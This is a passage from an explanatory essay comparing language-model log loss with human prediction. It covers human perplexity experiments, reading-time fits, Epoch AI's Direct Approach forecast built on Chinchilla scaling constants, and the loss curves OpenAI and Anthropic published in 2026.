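Counting correct first guesses ignores most of the probabilities a model assigns. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.3 gets no more credit than one that gives it 0.01, if both rank another token higher. The second experiment therefore estimated human perplexity. People can't write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues asked them to compare two. A player read up to 120 tokens of a web page and saw two candidates for the next token. One was the real continuation, and GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, had generated the other. The player chose one of eleven percentages, from 1% to 99%, for the chance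 that a given candidate was real.

Comparisons between tokens are enough to calculate the probability a person gives to the real token, because probabilities add up to one. If h(x) is the probability that the person gives to token x, and y is the real token, then h(y) is 1 divided by the sum of h(x)/h(y) over the whole vocabulary. For example, if there are only three tokens and the person thinks each of the other two is half as likely as y, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so h(y) is 0.5. A real vocabulary is too large to compare every token with y, so the researchers asked about only a few alternatives for each passage. They sampled likely ones from GPT-2 small and corrected for each token's chance of being sampled.

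This meant that a player who thought GPT-2's tokens looked just like real ones should answer 50% every time, which would reveal nothing. The researchers weighted the rewards so that players did best by reporting how likely they found each token in its own right. To pool the answers, they assumed that everyone has the same probabilities. The 54 participants made 1,640 comparisons, and their estimated perplexity was worse than GPT-2 small's.

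### How far to trust the result

Players had to guess in an unfamiliar format, since a token can be a fragment of a word or include a space. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the tokens that were whole words (62% of the total), the gap in accuracy shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether it shrank because the format had held people back or because the filter had removed rare names, which models predict better than people do. In the perplexity experiment, dropping the tokens that weren't words didn't change the conclusion.

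The players also had little practice. Even the seven who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored only between 26% and 32%. Five hours is very little compared with the years it takes to master a musical instrument. The researchers accept that some people might beat GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but think that even the best would be very unlikely to beat much larger models.

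The estimate of human perplexity is the weakest part of the work. Most people are bad at stating precise probabilities, some players found the scoring hard to understand, and they could choose from only eleven percentages. All of this could make people look worse than they are, although the researchers also tested the models with answers rounded to the same eleven values. The method could also make people look better than they are, because it tends to underestimate the loss of any predictor that differs a lot from GPT-2 small, by up to half a bit in their checks on models. The researchers therefore claim only "reasonable evidence" that human perplexity is high. The accuracy result doesn't depend on stating probabilities, and it agrees with an earlier study they cite, in which the combined guesses of 50 people on a podcast transcript were right 28% of the time and GPT-2's were right 36% of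 the time.

A 2020 presentation had claimed the opposite, giving people a perplexity of about 12 and GPT-3 one of 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to a study in which people rated how human various sentences looked, without predicting any words. The researchers in that study plotted the ratings of some weak models against their perplexities and extended the curve a long way, to the rating that human sentences received. Even if the extrapolation were sound, it would estimate the perplexity at which a model's writing looks human.

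### How a good predictor can write badly

People were consistently worse at predicting the next word than models such as GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, yet they wrote far more coherently than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor needs probabilities for all the plausible ones. A predictor also benefits from details unrelated to coherence, such as an author's punctuation habits, and from knowing about far more subjects than any person can.

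Log loss also penalises incoherence very lightly. Suppose a model is perfect except that it gives 1% of its probability to nonsensical tokens at every step. Its log loss is only 0.01 nats per token above the minimum, because −ln 0.99 is about 0.01. But a 200-token passage sampled from it has an 87% chance of containing some nonsense. A person would write the passage without any nonsense, but would do much worse than the model at guessing someone else's words.

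A model can therefore predict text better than people do and still write worse than they do. Log loss is more informative for comparing two models than for comparing a model with a person, because models of similar design are more likely to have reached their scores in similar ways.

### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2023) argued that, contrary to a common assumption, a system trained on human text can become more intelligent than the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. He supposes that the internet contains a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Someone who writes "8633, 89, 97" can pick 89 and 97 first and multiply them, but a predictor sees 8633 first and has to find its factors. If the primes had three hundred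 digits each, a computer could still multiply them in an instant, but no known method would let today's computers recover them from the product.

Much ordinary text is harder to predict than to write. Scientists write down what their experiment found, but a model has to predict the result before reading it. People also make mistakes without trying to, while a model has to predict which mistake is coming. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can guess a character's errors and play them convincingly without being error-prone herself. He concludes that the models' task is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if a system that learned to do it thought the way people do.

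Part of this argument can be proved. Log loss is lowest only when a model's probabilities equal the true ones. In a list where each product of two primes is followed by its factors, the true probabilities after the product are all on the factors, so a model with the lowest possible loss must be able to find them. The writers' ability therefore doesn't limit how much ability perfect prediction requires.

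The proof applies only at the minimum, and real models don't reach it. Suppose one token in a million is a digit of such a factor. A model that guesses these digits at random has a loss of about 2.3 nats on each, which raises its average loss by about two millionths of a nat, so training would hardly ever favour a model that could factor over one that couldn't. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't succeed with large primes. The proof doesn't establish his claim that real models will think unlike people, which is a conjecture about how training turns out.

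Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, made a similar point in a reply to Yudkowsky's post. He imagines a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But winning a third of the time isn't impressive. By the same reasoning, we can learn little about a model that predicts text imperfectly from how hard it is to predict text perfectly.

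Christiano agreed that a good enough predictor would become much smarter than a person. For models well short of that point, he thought it was an open question whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what people write or *by* predicting it. One could ask a model to forecast how a news story will turn out, then ask it to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the step-by-step reasoning gives a better forecast, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people worked out, which lead to right answers for the same reason they do when people use them. Christiano expected each approach to have advantages. A direct forecast can use a lot of knowledge that people lack, but he thought imitating human steps would be more useful for most economically valuable work.

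In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Jan Kulveit objected to how it compared the difficulty of the two tasks. He agreed that predicting text doesn't limit a model to human-level ability, but argued that brains also predict, from sensory evidence, and that doing so perfectly would be just as hard. For example, the physicists who found the Higgs boson had to predict the combined results of enormous numbers of particle collisions. According to Kulveit, Yudkowsky compares perfect performance at the model's task with an ordinary person's performance at the human one, and almost any task would look superhuman on those terms.

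Kulveit thought it more useful to ask how a system with limited resources would make predictions. The most efficient way to predict a systematic error is often to copy the process that causes it. For example, a small model might predict that someone will write 388 for 17 × 24 by doing the multiplication and leaving out the carry, as the person would. Random errors are not worth trying to predict, because they are as unpredictable as lottery numbers. A limited predictor may therefore think like a person in some respects and very differently in others.

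This criticism doesn't affect the proof, but it undermines the inference from the task's difficulty to how real models think. The experiments by Shlegeris and colleagues are another reason for caution. In 2019, GPT-2 was already better than people at predicting web text, but it wasn't better than them at writing or reasoning.

### Fitting reading times

Researchers can test whether models predict as people do, because readers also anticipate the next word and read predictable words faster. Surprisal, the usual measure of how unexpected a word is, is the same quantity as a model's loss on that word. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reviews research showing that reading time rises in a straight line with surprisal across more than 2.2 million data points from six English datasets. Researchers have also found that surprisal predicts reading times in eleven languages.

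There are two common ways to collect the times. In self-paced reading, people press a key to reveal each word, and a computer records the intervals. In eye tracking, a camera records how long the eyes rest on each word. Researchers then fit an equation such as

reading time = a + b × word length + c × position in the sentence + d × surprisal + error

Researchers fit the regression to reading times twice, once without the surprisal term and once with it, choosing the coefficients that best match the data each time. The gain in log-likelihood measures how much the language model's probabilities add to what simpler facts about the words already explain. Many studies also include how common each word is and the surprisal of the previous word or two, since a difficult word can slow reading of the next.

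Until about 2021, models that predicted text better also explained human reading times better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) describes how this relationship reversed as researchers tested more powerful models. One of the main studies, *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022), compared 17 models from three families, ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters. It used self-paced reading times from 181 people reading stories and eye-tracking data from 10 people reading newspaper editorials. In every family and on both datasets, the smallest model gave the best fit, and the fit got steadily worse as the models got larger and their perplexity fell.

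The amount of training also matters. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models of modern size fit human reading times most closely after about two billion training tokens. Llama 3, by comparison, trained on as many as 15 trillion words. Models thus become more like human readers early in training, then diverge from them as training continues.

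### Why better prediction gives a worse fit

The fit gets worse only when a model's predictions improve more on some words than on others. The decline therefore doesn't happen just because large models predict text better than people do. If a model's surprisal were exactly half of readers' surprisal on every word, the fitted equation would double the coefficient d and match the data just as well.

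Oh and Linzen give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". Most large models learned this fact from their training data, but many readers don't know it. The table uses invented numbers to show how this affects the fit. It leaves out word length and position, so each fitted time depends on surprisal alone.

| Word | Actual reading time | Small model's surprisal | Fitted time | Large model's surprisal | Fitted time |
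|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 200 ms | 1 bit | 200 ms | 1 bit | 243 ms |
| banana | 260 ms | 4 bits | 260 ms | 3 bits | 303 ms |
| Tupelo | 360 ms | 9 bits | 360 ms | 2 bits | 273 ms |

The large model predicts the words better, with a total surprisal of 6 bits instead of 14, but no straight line through its values fits the reading times well. The best line gives a time for "Tupelo" that is much too short and times for the other words that are too long. Oh and Schuler found the same pattern in real data when they compared 17 models. The larger the model, the more it underestimated reading times for names and overestimated them for function words such as conjunctions.

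Rare words account for most of the effect. Oh, Yue and Schuler (*Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, 2024) sorted the words in four collections of reading times into fifths by how common they are. Larger models' disadvantage was greatest in the rarest fifth, where their predictions had improved the most. They also followed one family of models through training and found that learning to predict rare words improved the fit to reading times at first, then made it worse as the models became too good at predicting those words.

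Besides this knowledge of facts and phrases, Oh and Linzen blame the models' short-term memory. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has access to every earlier word in its context. When a passage repeats, such a model predicts the second copy almost perfectly, while people speed up much less than they would if they remembered it word for word. Limiting a model's access to earlier words generally brings its surprisal closer to human reading times. Oh and Linzen describe the evidence for their account as preliminary, since most of it comes from ordinary texts not designed to test memory.

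### What reading times measure

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer another explanation, which puts less weight on the models' knowledge. They propose that reading times mainly reflect very simple statistics, such as how often a word occurs and how often it follows the word before it. Readers' eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, before the brain has fully worked the previous words into the meaning of the sentence. In eye-tracking data, Michaelov and Levy found that these simple statistics correlated with reading times better than statistics based on longer sequences did. Models also fitted reading times best at about the point in training when their predictions most resembled the simple statistics. On this account, large models fit badly because they use the whole context, while readers' eyes move on before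 the brain can do the same.

Both explanations may be partly right, and the second suggests that slower human judgements should be more like the predictions of large models. Some evidence supports this. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) used 3,085 unfinished sentences, each of which at least 100 people had completed with one word. For example, "He hated bees and feared encountering a…" drew answers such as "hive", "swarm" and "wasp". Larger models matched these answers better than smaller ones, although the largest had only 2.8 billion parameters. Even the best model gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three-quarters of people chose.

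Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, found something similar inside the models. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one produces a prediction. They extracted predictions from the earlier layers too. On one set of stories, the average gain in fit to self-paced reading times was 23.75 for layers between a fifth and two-fifths of the way through, and 7.11 for the last fifth. When people read the same stories by choosing each next word from two options, which takes longer, the gain was 4.26 for those earlier layers and 31.81 for the last fifth. The early layers of large models fitted fast reading at least as well as small models did. A large model may therefore compute something like a reader's quick expectations before it reaches its own more accurate prediction.

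Given these results, the decline shows only that the final predictions of large models are a worse guide to how fast people read, not that the models are less human-like in every respect.

"Human" can refer to a text's writers or its readers, and the reading studies separate the two. Log loss compares a model with the writers, and whoever wrote about Elvis's birthplace knew it was Tupelo. Reading times compare it with people seeing the text for the first time. A model that matched the human text distribution perfectly would have the combined knowledge of all the writers, which no single reader has. Once a model predicts text better than human readers do, a lower loss can mean that it knows more about what people write while becoming less like any one person.

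Oh and Linzen recommend making models worse at prediction so that they resemble readers more closely. They suggest weakening the models' memory for earlier words, removing facts that most readers don't know, and training on far less text. An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, and teams in the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, already train models on no more than that. These models learn a good deal of grammar, but researchers don't yet know whether they also avoid the superhuman memory that makes models less like human readers.

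## Epoch AI's Direct Approach: how much text it takes to tell a model from a person

Log loss is connected to the imitation game because a model's KL divergence from human text determines how much text an ideal judge needs to tell the two apart. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, used this connection in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* to estimate how much computing power would be enough to train a model that could do a scientist's work. They called their method the Direct Approach because it extrapolates log loss, whereas the best-known earlier forecast relied on comparisons with the brain.

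### Indistinguishable, therefore competent

The method assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a model did a task worse than people do, its output would differ from theirs, and a good enough judge could use that difference to identify the model. Turing's game makes much the same assumption.

Barnett and Besiroglu define k-performance as the average amount of a model's output, measured in tokens for text, that a judge needs to reliably distinguish it from a human expert's. Their example is a chess program with a k-performance of 250 moves when the judge is a grandmaster. Most games end well before move 250, so the judge usually can't identify the program from a single game, and the program presumably plays about as well as a grandmaster or better.

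Barnett and Besiroglu point out that a program can be very good at Go and still be easy to tell from a person. Training a model until nobody can distinguish it from an expert might therefore take far more computing power than training it to be as good as the expert. They therefore treat their result as an upper bound on the computing power needed to match the expert's skill.

### How an ideal judge decides

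The ideal judge, who knows the exact probabilities for both people and the model, starts with even odds that a person wrote the text. After each token, the judge divides the probability that people would write it by the probability that the model would, and multiplies the odds by the result. The judge stops when the odds reach 9 to 1 in either direction, which is 90% confidence. Statisticians call this a sequential probability ratio test.

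Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the judge needs a total of log 9, or 2.20 nats, of evidence. If the text is human, the average evidence per token is the KL divergence, so

tokens needed ≈ log(odds threshold) / KL divergence per token

For example, when asked for 17 × 24, people answered 408 with probability 0.9 and 388 with probability 0.1, while one model's probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01. Each 408 is therefore slight evidence for the model (0.095 nats), and each 388 is strong evidence for people (2.30 nats). When the answers come from many different people, the evidence averages 0.1445 nats per answer in favour of people, so the judge needs about 15 answers. Requiring 99% confidence raises the threshold to log 99, or 4.60 nats, and roughly doubles the number needed.

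This formula slightly overstates the amount of text needed. A judge who stops at 90% confidence is wrong one time in ten, so the evidence for the right answer averages 0.9 log 9 − 0.1 log 9, or 0.8 log 9. Barnett and Besiroglu's fuller formula accounts for this and gives about a fifth less text.

A less obvious problem is that the judge gathers evidence at a different rate when the model wrote the answers. In the example, the model's answers provide only 0.071 nats each, so the judge needs about 31 of them. The fuller formula has a version for each case, but log loss gives only the rate for human text. The two rates are often similar when the distributions are close, but they can be very different.

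### Slower judges

People fall far short of the ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence at every step by a constant, the slowdown factor. A judge with a slowdown of 50 needs fifty times as much text as the ideal judge. They show that a judge who notices only one clue in fifty, but weighs it correctly, needs the same amount on average.

Epoch AI also published *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), in which the forecaster Nuño Sempere called the approach elegant but found the slowdown factor irritating. Judges who knew that they updated too slowly could estimate by how much and correct for it. Judges who overlook most of the clues can't do this, so the slowdown is easier to defend if it describes overlooked clues. Sempere suspected that people also have an error rate, sometimes mistaking evidence for one side as evidence for the other. The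 Finnish trial supports this, because judges who relied on language there were wrong more often than right. More text of the same kind would presumably have made them surer of the wrong answer, which a slowdown factor can't represent.

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. Epoch AI had no reliable data of this kind when it made its forecast.

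### The Chinchilla law

The remaining step is to predict a model's KL divergence from the computing power that goes into training it. Barnett and Besiroglu took the prediction from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who had trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the final losses with the equation

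L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the network's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to its limited training. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving the floor E, which Hoffmann and colleagues said "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". If so, the other two terms add up to the KL divergence.

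The study's advice was to increase model size and training data at the same rate. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, a model four times as large that had used the same computing power. The law is usually named after Chinchilla.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the size term is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 = 0.083 and the data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 0.163. The model's loss is therefore about 0.25 nats per token above the floor, E. An ideal judge needs 2.20/0.247, or about 9 tokens, to recognise it with 90% confidence. A judge fifty times slower needs about 445 tokens, roughly a page of text.

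In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and found that the published equation with these constants fitted them badly. This was partly because β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. One of the original team's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values. The table shows how the constants affect the amount of text a judge needs to recognise Chinchilla.

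| Constants | Floor (nats) | Gap above the floor (nats) | Tokens for an ideal judge | Tokens at a slowdown of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.69 | 0.247 | 9 | 445 |
| Published, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.227 | 10 | 483 |
| Re-estimated in 2024 | 1.817 | 0.157 | 14 | 700 |

The first and last versions predict almost the same total loss for Chinchilla, 1.94 and 1.97 nats. They differ mainly in how much of that loss is the floor, and a better floor estimate is enough to raise the amount of text needed to tell the model from a person by more than half.

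### From tokens to a date

Epoch AI polled its staff for the two numbers that the theory doesn't supply. In Barnett and Besiroglu's report, the slowdown ranges from about 10 at the 15th percentile to about 289 at the 85th. The length of text over which a model must remain indistinguishable from a person ranges from 3,129 to 141,714 tokens between the same percentiles. The staff had scientific papers in mind, which average about 5,600 tokens.

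The middle values are a slowdown of about 53 and a length of about 21,000 tokens. An ideal judge would then need about 395 tokens, so the gap has to fall to 0.0056 nats, about 44 times smaller than Chinchilla's. With the rounded constants, reaching that gap takes about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps), compared with 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. With the re-estimated constants, it takes about 8 × 10³¹, more than 300 times less. The estimates differ this much because two curves that are close over the range of models people have trained can diverge widely when extended this far.

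Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combined the requirement with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Because the requirement is only an upper bound, the model shifted it towards 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the largest training run at the time, so that a requirement of 10³⁹ became 10³⁵. Epoch AI calls even this a "soft" bound. Barnett made a separate adjustment in a discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, putting his central estimate at about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude.

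The forecast gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029. The 2023 version gave a median of 2036, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, and the version that Convergence Analysis, a research group, examined in May 2024 gave 2033. Epoch AI's list of updates includes faster growth in spending and in algorithmic efficiency, but no new measurement of how well people can recognise a model's writing.

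The forecast depends heavily on those human judgements. Convergence Analysis found that requiring ten times as much indistinguishable text moved the median from 2033 to 2057. Assuming that judges are only two to five times slower than ideal moved it to 2076. A better judge makes the date later because the model has to match human text more closely to pass as human. This is strange for a forecast of capability, since what a model can do doesn't depend on who is judging it. Convergence Analysis also reports that using the re-estimated Chinchilla constants in a related version of the model brought the date forward.

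Economic assumptions can move the date just as far. Hadshar replaced Epoch AI's early figures for spending and algorithmic progress with forecasts from superforecasters, people with excellent prediction records, who took part in a 2022 tournament. They expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 34% to 91%. This moved the median date for transformative AI to 2065. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly about economic growth on the scale expected from such AI, they put the chance at 3.75%.

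### Whether the floor is the entropy of text

The whole calculation depends on the distance to the floor, E. Nobody can observe E, so researchers infer it by fitting a curve to the losses of real models and extending it. Sempere said that the law has four adjustable constants besides the shape of the formula, and that E seems to be a fifth, because researchers can only estimate it together with the others.

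The estimated floor sometimes depends on which equation is fitted. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two equations to losses on computer code. Chinchilla's equation gave a substantial floor, while another, called Farseer, gave one close to zero. *Skaling* (2026) compared how well several equations predicted results for models outside the range used for fitting, and Chinchilla's did worse than a newer one in most of the tests.

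The floor also seems to depend on more than the text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same kind of law to models that fill in a whole passage gradually instead of writing from left to right, and found a higher floor. Since the fitted floor changes with the type of model, it must include something besides the text's entropy. Context matters too. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* explains that the entropy of the next token can only fall, on average, as a predictor sees more of the preceding text. A law fitted to models that read a page at a time therefore can't give the floor for models that read a whole book.

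Writers still commonly equate E with the entropy of natural text, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does. The error hardly matters for Hoffmann and colleagues' original purpose, because the floor is the same however a developer divides computing power between model size and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that the advice on this division holds up well. The Direct Approach needs a much more precise estimate of the floor. With the middle values above, it requires a gap of 0.0056 nats between a model's loss and the floor, but Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03. Even a developer who measured a model's loss perfectly couldn't tell whether it had met the target.

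### When a model continues its own writing

Log loss tests a model only on passages that people wrote, but when a model writes, it has to continue its own text. One odd word makes the context slightly unlike anything in the training data, which makes another odd word more likely, and so on. The judge in the Direct Approach has to recognise text that the model wrote this way, which log loss doesn't directly measure.

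In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), Cao, Valiant and Liang measured how quickly such errors build up. They compared a base model's log loss on human text with its entropy, which is its average log loss on text it samples itself. The two are equal for a perfect model. The model's writing tends to become incoherent if the entropy is too high and repetitive if it is too low. They tested models with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, stories and programming problems, with up to 1,024 tokens per sample.

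As a passage went on, loss per token stayed level or fell slightly on human text, while entropy kept rising on the models' own writing. Larger models did little better on articles and stories, where the discrepancy shrank roughly in proportion to model size raised to the power −0.05. Even with an exponent of −0.10, reducing it tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. The discrepancy shrank faster on code, with an exponent of about −0.3.

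Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words and ideas are responsible. A model inevitably learns some of these from a single example, so when it produces one, it has learned little about what should follow. More training data provides more examples of them but also introduces new rare words and ideas. Code has fewer of these than prose, which would explain the difference.

Pinsker's inequality limits how much compounding errors can matter for an ideal judge. If the gap per token times the length of the text is below 1.28 nats, no judge who starts with even odds can be right more than 90% of the time, even when errors compound. For Chinchilla, with the rounded constants, that covers about five tokens. The slowdown factor extends the claim to 445 tokens, where the inequality guarantees nothing. Cao and colleagues quote a bound from earlier work that also weakens as the text gets longer. If the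 gap is ε, the entropy at step t can differ from the log loss by as much as ε + √(εt). With a gap of 0.25, this is 1.75 nats at the ninth token but almost 11 at the 440th, which is about the entropy of picking words at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Real models do much better than this worst case, but their log loss doesn't show why.

Chatbots can write long, coherent answers. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature or training a model to follow instructions reduces the entropy of its writing but increases its log loss on human text. Developers thus make the writing more coherent by moving the model's probabilities further from the human ones. An ideal judge might need less text to tell the improved model from a person, even though readers would probably prefer its writing.

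### Rare but decisive failures

Sempere also questioned the assumption that a judge's confidence rises gradually to the threshold and stops there. A model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make a mistake that leaves no doubt it isn't human, as image generators did when they drew hands with the wrong number of fingers.

Log loss penalises such failures lightly, as the earlier example of nonsensical tokens showed, and the slowdown factor makes the problem worse. Suppose a model matches scientists exactly except for occasional blunders that no scientist would make. Suppose also that the judge's slowdown is 50 and the model has to remain indistinguishable for a 5,600-token paper. An ideal judge would then need 112 tokens to tell the two apart, which allows a gap of 0.0196 nats. One blunder every 51 tokens would produce about that gap, so the model could meet the log loss requirement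 while making over a hundred blunders in every paper.

A real judge would notice the first or second blunder. The slowdown of 50 is reasonable for faint statistical differences, such as a slightly unusual rate of commas, but wrong for obvious mistakes. A single average doesn't show which kind makes up most of the gap, so that has to be determined empirically. If faint differences make up most of it, a model may be competent long before it reaches the target. But if most of it is blunders, a model could reach the target and still be useless as a scientist, and the method would not give a valid upper bound.

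There is some reason to expect the remaining errors to be on difficult material. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) found that models learn frequent material first and rare material only at larger sizes. Specialist knowledge is rare in web text, so a model could nearly match human text on average and still lack much of that knowledge.

### Average authors and experts

Even a perfect match to human text implies only that the model is as competent as the people who wrote it. A model that matches everyone who answers 17 × 24 gets it wrong as often as they do, one time in ten. Barnett and Besiroglu need a model that matches scientists, but, as they acknowledge, the Chinchilla law describes text from the internet. This gap in the argument is serious, because *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that changing a model's training data substantially altered the relationship between its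 loss on one collection of text and its loss on another, while changing the tokenizer or the network's design made little difference. A given loss on web pages therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed loss on scientific papers.

A scientific paper is also an incomplete record of the work, since it usually leaves out failed attempts and reports measurements that somebody had to make. When a perfect predictor of papers reached the results of a new experiment, it would give each possible result the right probability given the text so far, and sampling would pick one. A judge who had only the text couldn't distinguish the paper from a real one, but nobody would have done the experiment. It is much safer to infer competence from indistinguishability for a proof or a computer program, because a reader can check the work on the page. Sempere raised a related doubt about whether the method's statistical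 assumptions, which require text to have stable long-run patterns, hold for papers that contain new discoveries.

### The forecast in late 2026

By December 2026 AI had not changed the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. This fits the forecast's median of 2029 or later, so it is too early to judge the forecast. The assumption that capable AI might arrive well before indistinguishable AI is easier to assess.

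*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports losses for base models given 512 bytes of context. The best model it lists, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte, against an estimated floor of 0.593. By Barnett and Besiroglu's formula, an ideal judge would need about 72 bytes, or a dozen words, to recognise it as a model. A judge fifty times slower would need about 600 words, a seventh of an average scientific paper. These results depend on the estimated floor. The paper also considers a floor of 0.638, which would leave no gap, so no amount of text would be enough.

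If the lower floor is roughly right, open base models are still some way from writing a full paper that could pass as a scientist's. But AI systems can already prove important new theorems and carry out some research tasks without help. Much of this ability comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results whether or not a person would have written them. Barnett and Besiroglu were therefore right to allow for a more efficient route to capability than imitation. Developers have now taken that route, so the computing power that perfect imitation would require is of little use for predicting when AI will be able to do a scientist's work.

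## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Anyone can measure the loss of a model like Kimi-K2-Base, because its weights are public. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private, and did not publish their losses until late 2026. On 22 November OpenAI published the log losses of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5. On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve, which goes back to the first Claude. These figures let researchers compare loss with ability in some of the world's most capable models.

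### Pachocki's case for a shared measure

Pachocki argues that most of the many techniques used in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. If he is right, the predictor's loss should indicate how much intelligence there is to harness.

His main evidence is the order in which abilities appeared as OpenAI's loss fell. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could also make good use of a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *OpenAI又想叫暂停*, 苏 (2026) reports Pachocki saying that researchers watched on Slack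 as the model solved one problem after another that they had thought about for years. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

The small differences between these numbers compound with every token. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log loss on OpenAI's chart uses natural logarithms, so GPT-3.5's 0.99 is a perplexity of 2.69. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best released model on the chart, has a loss of 0.761 and a perplexity of 2.14. Over 100 tokens of real code, the difference of 0.229 nats per token means GPT-6.2 Astra gives the whole passage almost nine billion times as much probability as GPT-3.5 does.

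Loss also has practical advantages. Once models solve nearly all of a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, it stops distinguishing between them, whereas loss can keep falling. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives two more of Pachocki's reasons. A falling loss may give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for, and developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, which is riskier.

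*OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) summarises several weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Developers use different test texts, loss doesn't directly measure useful work, and a chain of thought can greatly improve a model's answers without changing its loss. Nobody knows the entropy of the test text either, which is the floor for the loss, and a small fall in loss near that floor might bring a large gain in ability. A fall from 0.761 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the remaining KL divergence if the floor for OpenAI's test text is 0.60, but only 15% if it is 0.30.

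The list of levels is weaker evidence than it looks, because people matched the abilities to the losses afterwards. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The later models also had better post-training, so the mathematics that appeared at 0.76 did not come from pretraining alone.

### A fall seven times as fast

Cotra and Denain work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted OpenAI's losses with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before that month the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten. A faster fall is surprising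 at any of these ratios, because a curve that follows a scaling law like Chinchilla's should flatten as it approaches the floor.

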